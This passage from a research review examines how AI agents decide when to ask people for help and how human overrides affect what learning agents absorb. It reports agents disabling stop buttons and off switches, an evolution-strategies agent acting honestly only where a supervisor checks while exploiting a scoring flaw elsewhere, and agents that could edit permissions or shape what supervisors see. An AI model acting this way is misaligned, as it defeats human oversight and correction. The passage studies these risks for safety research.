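| From Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 623 | +28.9 points | −14.8 points |

Both changes increased interventions by the same amount but had opposite results. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.9 points from more acceptable interventions but lost 20.7 points by giving up acceptable silences. The full results suggest why. The experts had rejected nearly half of the smaller Qwen model's silences but only about a quarter of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, so offers could more easily improve on the Qwen model's silences. The recovery and disruption condition applies here too, with silence as the default. However, the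 comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. For example, the larger Qwen model may make better offers.

Models seem to raise better alerts when they look things up first. When a model had read at least one relevant file or database record, the experts accepted 59% of its alerts, and 41% when it had not. Part of the gap exists because better models look up more, but about 9 points remained after the researchers adjusted for the model and the situation. A good agent may also do a lot of research and then say nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran about 17 commands on average before its acceptable silences, slightly more than before its acceptable interventions.

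Among well-timed responses that the experts rejected, alerts tended to give too little help and actions tended to do too much. In one scenario, a stored note authorised the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had also read the restriction, but it added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning. These details might have been useful, but the expert judged them excessive because the note did not authorise them.

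HALO evaluates one response at a time, so it doesn't measure how people react to repeated offers of help. An offer that seems acceptable alone may be irritating after nine others the same day.

### Predicting when a user will step in

Another approach is to learn from the moments when people take over. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with a web agent. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and the participants chose the rest. They stepped in to correct errors, to state preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to deal with awkward parts of web pages.

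The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

- *hands-off* users, who almost never intervened
- *hands-on* users, who intervened often and took many steps themselves
- *collaborative* users, who made short corrections and gave control back
- *takeover* users, who intervened rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves

They then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict.

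| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the sessions | 85.3% | 0.302 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. It runs from 0 to 1.

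The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 points, but the untrained models were right less than a quarter of the time. The best trained model only matched the accuracy of never predicting an intervention. Its scores imply that it flagged 16 of the 251 test steps and was right about eight of them. Users stepped in at 37 steps, so it missed about 29. The model did better than random flagging, which would be right only about one time in seven, but an agent that relied on the model would miss most of the moments when its user wanted control.

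The researchers nevertheless put trained models into a browser extension that asked the user to step in only when the models predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original agent, on questions about matters such as control, effort and speed.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the predictions were useful. Only four of the 16 people had used the original agent, and no one was randomly assigned to one version or the other. The ratings also don't measure whether people completed more tasks. The original agent asked for confirmation much more often, so people may simply have liked getting fewer questions. Comparing the new agent with one that asks equally often but at random moments would separate the two explanations, as Vasudev and colleagues did with their critic.

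Predicting when users will step in is also a flawed target, because people sometimes miss the agent's mistakes and sometimes take over when it would have managed. A perfect predictor would reproduce both errors. Predicting interventions works better for preferences, which only the user knows, than for hidden dangers.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study covers far more people but is observational. It counts questions and interruptions per turn, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

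New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more corrections from anyone.

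Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than an error. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The agent also stopped more often on its own as tasks got harder. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while users interrupted it only slightly more often.

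| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Most of the others sought information or a preference.

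Asking more on harder tasks is sensible, but it doesn't show that the questions came at the right moments. To show that, Anthropic would have to compare runs in which the agent asked with matching runs in which it carried on. The company acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary. It also trains Claude to ask by creating ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing, so the number of questions partly reflects the strength of that reward. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, which is another source of error.

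Some of these habits may have changed since Anthropic made auto mode the default, because many newcomers no longer start by approving every command.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will say nothing when it is confidently wrong. Better calibration doesn't remove the problem, because a perfectly calibrated agent that takes 1,000 actions with 99% confidence in each will get about ten wrong and ask about none of them. An agent that also weighs the stakes, as Dong and colleagues propose, would ask before dangerous actions, but only if it recognises the danger, which it won't if it is certain that `~` is an ordinary folder.

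KnowNo has the same gap. If several wrong options pass the cutoff, the robot asks for help and the person can stop it, but if a wrong option is the only one that passes, the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee limits how often this can happen but doesn't prevent the worst cases.

An obvious remedy is to ask the same model repeatedly. Ren and colleagues tested a version of this by putting each question to the model 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counting its answers. In some scenarios the model never chose the right option, so counting its answers could not have revealed the mistake. The method also took 20 times as much computation.

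Calibrating against known answers works better, but it makes the system ask more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still reached its 85% target for choosing the right plan by asking for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%. Calibration protects against kinds of overconfidence that appear in the calibration scenarios, but not against new kinds that appear once the robot is in use.

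Yuan and colleagues also give the model the predicted result of each movement to judge, and let it reject every option. Without calibration, their checking model sometimes picked a faulty movement when every option was bad. Their full method did 30% better than uncalibrated methods in ambiguous situations. But it depends on the predictions, so a wrong one could make a bad movement look safe.

Other remedies don't rely on the agent's confidence to decide when it should ask. SURE-Act, the controller that learned from trying out different kinds of action, can make an agent ask when it would otherwise have gone ahead, though its overall gain was small and uncertain. Anthropic's checking program also reviews commands regardless of how confident the agent is.

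A simpler rule would be for the agent to ask before every irreversible action, however confident it is. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so the rule would add about eight questions per 1,000 actions. That might be few enough for people to read each one carefully, but none of these studies tested whether they would. The rule would also need a separate program to identify irreversible actions, because a mistaken agent might classify one as routine.

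## How being overridden changes what a system learns

If an agent is still learning, a rule that makes it ask before every irreversible action can change what it does on every later run, because each override becomes part of the experience it learns from.

If a person steers a delivery robot away from a glass door, the robot may learn to avoid glass doors, which is presumably what the person wanted. It may instead learn to avoid the corridor where people grab its controls. Or it may learn that heading for glass doors is harmless, because it has ended up somewhere safe every time, and that lesson fails once nobody is there to intervene. Which lesson it learns depends largely on how the learning algorithm accounts for the override.

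### A robot, a doorway and a stop control

In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves its policy by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. For example, a robot might learn this way on a grid three squares wide and two deep. It starts at the bottom left, gets 10 points for reaching the bottom right, and loses 1 point for each move. The straight route takes two moves and passes through a doorway, where a supervisor stops the robot on half of its trips. A stop ends the trip, and the robot gains or loses nothing more. The detour through the top row takes four moves, and nobody stops the robot there. A button beside the start disables the supervisor's stop control, and pressing it takes one move.

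| Route | Result if nobody intervenes | Average with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the doorway | 8 | 3.5 |
| Press the button, then go straight | 7 | 7 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |

A robot that learns the values in the middle column goes straight and lets the supervisor stop it, while one that learns those in the last column disables the stop control if there is a button for that, and otherwise takes the detour.

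Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted agents that learn the middle column. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Fetching boxes now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes fetched. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. In symbols,

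*V*\*(*h*ₜ) − *V*π(*h*ₜ) → 0

where *h*ₜ is the history up to time *t*, interruptions included, *V*\* is the value of acting perfectly from then on without interruptions, and *V*π is the value of following the learned policy.

Two standard algorithms differ on this. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how well things will go after action *a* in state *s*, and after every step they move that estimate towards a target. With *r* for the reward just received, *s*′ for the next state and γ for the discount on later rewards, the targets are

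- Q-learning: *r* + γ·max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in the next state
- Sarsa: *r* + γ·*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action the agent actually takes next

With γ = 1 on the grid, moving on from the doorway is worth 9 and stopping there is worth 0. Q-learning values entering the doorway at −1 + 9 = 8, however often the supervisor stops the robot. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken and gets −1 + (9 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also repaired Sarsa by computing its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

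The proof treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so the program must record that the robot stopped. If it records the action the robot attempted, moving on from the doorway appears to succeed only half the time and gets a value of 4.5. Q-learning then also values the doorway at 3.5 and learns to press the button.

The guarantee also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the stop command must sometimes fail. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the command fails 10% of the time on the robot's hundredth visit to a square and 1% of the time on the ten-thousandth. Those failure rates may be acceptable in a corridor, but hardly at the edge of a cliff, where an engineer would do better to get the missing experience from a simulator.

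An agent should sometimes take interruptions into account. If a warehouse shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, a robot should finish delivering what it is carrying before then. Orseau and Armstrong left that case open and thought it might need a completely different solution.

### Which algorithms take overrides into account

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They add one function to the usual Markov decision process:

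*P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*)

This is the probability that the system carries out action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

They then worked out what different algorithms learn. Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions, and so does "virtual" Sarsa, which is essentially the repaired version. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call "empirical", allows for changes to its future actions but not to the current one. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that score best, allow for every change. Virtual Sarsa disregards overrides even though it learns about the policy it is following. This rules out the explanation earlier researchers had suspected, that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns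 about its own policy (Sarsa) or a different one (Q-learning).

In one experiment on oversight, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and both have a scoring flaw it can exploit. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in the real task. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

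| Algorithm | Task chosen | Policy in the simulation | Policy in the real task | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −3 (aborted) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest work | Exploit | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Policies that pass the check score higher, so the algorithm keeps them, even though nobody programmed the agent to deceive. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here despite its terrible score, because its failures make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor.

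They also tested the algorithms on two small grids from earlier research. On one, the agent could disable its off switch. On the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the desired behavior on both grids by recording the intended action when whisky changes the agent's move and the executed action when a supervisor changes it, but must know in advance which changes the agent should plan around.

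These proofs cover programs that store a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera or an agent that reads text. They are still a reason for caution about methods that reward an agent for its overall results. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made to disregard interruptions, and evolution strategies, which are one such method, do not disregard them by default.

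### Blocking actions and penalising them

An agent that disregards overrides learns nothing from them, so it keeps proposing the forbidden action and always needs its supervisor. (The theorem that a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance likewise requires the filter to stay on.) An obvious remedy is to penalise the action as well as block it.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human overrides in three Atari games. Certain events counted as catastrophes, such as the paddle in *Pong* going near the bottom of the screen. A person watched a new agent play for about four and a half hours, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the supervision.

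Supervised agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. An agent that was penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them never stopped causing catastrophes. Even the blocked *Pong* agent attempted one about 12 times in every 1,000 games. It stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and made it always choose its preferred action. The attempts probably continued because once the agent avoided an action, it stopped seeing examples of the penalty, and later training overwrote what it had learned.

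Results were worse in *Road Runner*, where agents can score more by deliberately dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. After 16 million frames, the agent's random exploration found a way of dying in a corner of the screen that the network didn't recognise as a catastrophe. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent.

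Human labour is another obstacle. The time needed is

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong*, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four and a half hours of watching (0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one decision in 100,000 involved a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days, because catastrophes become rarer as the agent gets safer.

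### Copying the person who takes over

Roboticists had meanwhile been using takeovers to teach robots what to do. The simplest way to teach a robot by example is to record an expert and train the robot to copy each action. The robot's small errors then lead it into situations the expert never encountered, where it makes larger ones. In the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long produces a hundred times the error. With DAgger, a method from 2011, the robot acts and the expert says what it should have done in the states it reaches, which reduces the hundredfold increase to tenfold.

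People find it hard to judge the right action while someone else is steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore let the expert take control whenever the robot seemed to be in danger and keep it until the danger had passed. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers became new training examples. In simulated driving between parked cars, the resulting policy learned faster and more steadily than one trained with DAgger or by simply copying the expert, as measured by collisions and departures from the road.

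HG-DAgger also used the timing of takeovers. The driving policy consisted of several neural networks, and each time the expert stepped in, the system recorded how much their outputs differed. The average difference over the last quarter of takeovers became the threshold above which the policy was treated as too uncertain to drive safely. HG-DAgger suggests later using this threshold to hand control automatically to a more cautious controller.

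Watching a robot constantly is tiring, and nobody can do it for a large fleet. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help within a budget. The robot asks when its networks disagree, which suggests the situation is unfamiliar, or when it estimates a high risk of failing the task. If the supervisor accepts requests at 1% of steps, the method sets the threshold for each measure at the level that only 1% of past states exceeded. The robot takes control back only when its estimated risk is below the median and its own choice of action is close to the person's.

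That stricter condition for returning control makes takeovers longer but fewer. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

number of takeovers × (switching delay + actions per takeover)

If each takeover adds a delay of 10 steps, 100 actions of human help take 150 steps when split into five takeovers, but 120 when split into two. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With the method being tested, the robots did 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better on their own task.

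The budget is practical, but it doesn't measure whether help is worthwhile. A robot that rarely fails will still ask for help in the riskiest 1% of its states.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Copying works poorly when the person is not very good at the task. A safety driver may prevent a collision by braking hard at the last moment, but a car should not learn to brake that late. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its method gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. From this reward alone, the robot learns to act so that people don't take over.

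They tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. The table gives scores for a robotic hand learning to turn a pen, where 100 is the score of a very good policy.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With an expert who scored only 10, the robot reached 64, and most of that depended on when the expert took over. After about 20 minutes of training with a human operator, a physical robot using the method could insert a tightly fitting peg every time.

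The simulated experts, however, used a separate and often much better estimate of how well the robot was doing, and responded to it correctly about 95% of the time. When Luo and colleagues made that estimate worse, the robot learned less. The table therefore describes learning from an unusual kind of expert, who may be unable to do the task but almost always recognises a poor action.

RLIF also trains the robot to avoid being interrupted, which safe interruptibility is meant to prevent. On the grid, the straight route now earns −0.5 on average, because the supervisor stops half the trips. The detour and the button that disables the stop control both earn 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer the detour. This hardly matters for a robot arm that can affect the operator only by doing the task better, but it matters a great deal for a software agent that can edit its own permissions or choose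 what its supervisor sees.

### How real people take over

Recent methods mostly combine takeovers with a reward for completing the task. HIL-SERL (2025) adds the person's actions to the robot's stored experience and uses reinforcement learning to determine which were useful. UniIntervene++ (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person only as a backup.

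Much of this work was developed with simulated people. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked the simulations against eight real people, who each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. Before a takeover, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, but its last action was about as good as its other actions. RLIF's simulated experts, by contrast, respond to single bad actions. A predictor based on stalled progress identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, against 45% for one based on the quality of the latest action. The progress-based predictor was still poor, because only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened.

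The corrections were often inefficient. For each human action, the researchers estimated how many steps the robot would then need to reach its goal, and divided that by the number needed after the best possible action, so a score of 1 is optimal. The average was 3.16 for takeover actions and 1.91 for the demonstrations people had recorded in advance. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than an expert policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from its goal than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

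Part of this may be measurement error, because the step counts are estimates from a neural network that may be less accurate in the unusual positions where people take over. Participants also worked from two camera views with a restricted controller, and people with better equipment might do better. But the demonstrations were measured with the same kind of estimate and scored much closer to optimal, so taking over a robot in difficulty does seem harder than doing the task from the start.

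If so, the moment a person chooses to step in may tell the robot more than the action they then take. A takeover is fairly good evidence that the last stretch was going badly, while each corrective action is only somewhat more likely than not to beat the robot's own. The timing doesn't reveal which earlier action was at fault, though. RLIF penalises only the last one, which is probably the wrong one if progress stalled much earlier. (HiSentinel, the supervisor for coding agents, avoids this by learning from judgments made with hindsight about each action.)

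Q-OIL keeps the corrections. It gives the robot a small bonus for the steps people took, mildly encourages it to copy them, and uses the task reward to determine which ones helped. The robot could learn to get stuck because a rescue earns a bonus. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and uses only the second to judge later states. The bonus therefore applies to the person's steps and not to the mistakes before them. In tests that merged the two estimates, larger bonuses made the robot perform worse.

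Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL, which used the corrections as rough directions, had the highest success rates. Neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL's method learned the tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, so the timing of takeovers was not enough by itself to learn the tasks, at least with so little training.

On physical robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the alternatives'. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With Q-OIL, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the best alternative, and a person controlled it for 18% of the training steps instead of 25%. In another test, it successfully poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 attempts instead of 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single person supervised the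 training on three other physical tasks, so those results are weak evidence of how well the method works with different supervisors.

### The off-switch game

An override can also be evidence about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to examine when a robot would do better to leave its off switch working. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for a person, and it is considering an action worth *U* to that person, but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

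Acting is worth E[*U*], the average value of *U*, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges perfectly allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. The result of waiting is then whichever is larger, *U* or 0, so

value of deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)]

Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* or 0, its average can't be below E[*U*] or 0. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better when *U* could be either positive or negative.

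Suppose *U* is +1 with probability 60% and −2 with probability 40%. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the person misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.8*e*.

| How often the person is wrong | Value of deferring |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 |
| 30% of the time | 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18 |
| 43% of the time | about 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |

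If the person it asks is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the robot does better to switch itself off than to ask. The testers in Anthropic's approval study erred mostly by approving dangerous commands, 86% of which they let through. If a person approved dangerous actions at that rate and also approved every good one, deferring to them would be worth about −0.09, which is better than acting without asking but worse than doing nothing.

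Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the result depends on the person's judgment. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Their analysis assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions are usually unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error and any beliefs about *U*. To apply this, a designer still has to find out how often people are wrong.

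A more serious objection is that the reason to defer disappears as the robot becomes confident. If it puts the chance that *U* is +1 at 99%, acting is worth 0.97 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.99. Deferring is therefore worse if the person is wrong more than 2% of the time. Acting without deferring is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but a confidently mistaken robot bypasses the person in the cases where the switch matters most. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people with several kinds of limited rationality and likewise find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

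Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

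The game also omits any loss from waiting. If asking takes time worth 0.2 to the person in the example, deferring to someone who is wrong 30% of the time is worth −0.02, and the robot should switch itself off. Benavoli and colleagues include a penalty for communication in their model for this reason.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the robot aims at whatever the person wants. The robot on the grid earns a fixed 10 for a delivery, so under its reward a stop is only a loss, never a sign that the delivery was a bad idea. E[max(*U*, 0)] therefore gives it no reason to leave the button alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) drops the assumption of built-in uncertainty and extends the problem to many steps, with the agent either acting alone or asking for oversight at each one. The incentive to ask then comes from the rewards the agent learns from, and is only as good as those rewards. Training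 could still produce the kind of policy that Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategies found, which behaved as intended in the simulation that the supervisor checked but exploited the flaw in the real task.
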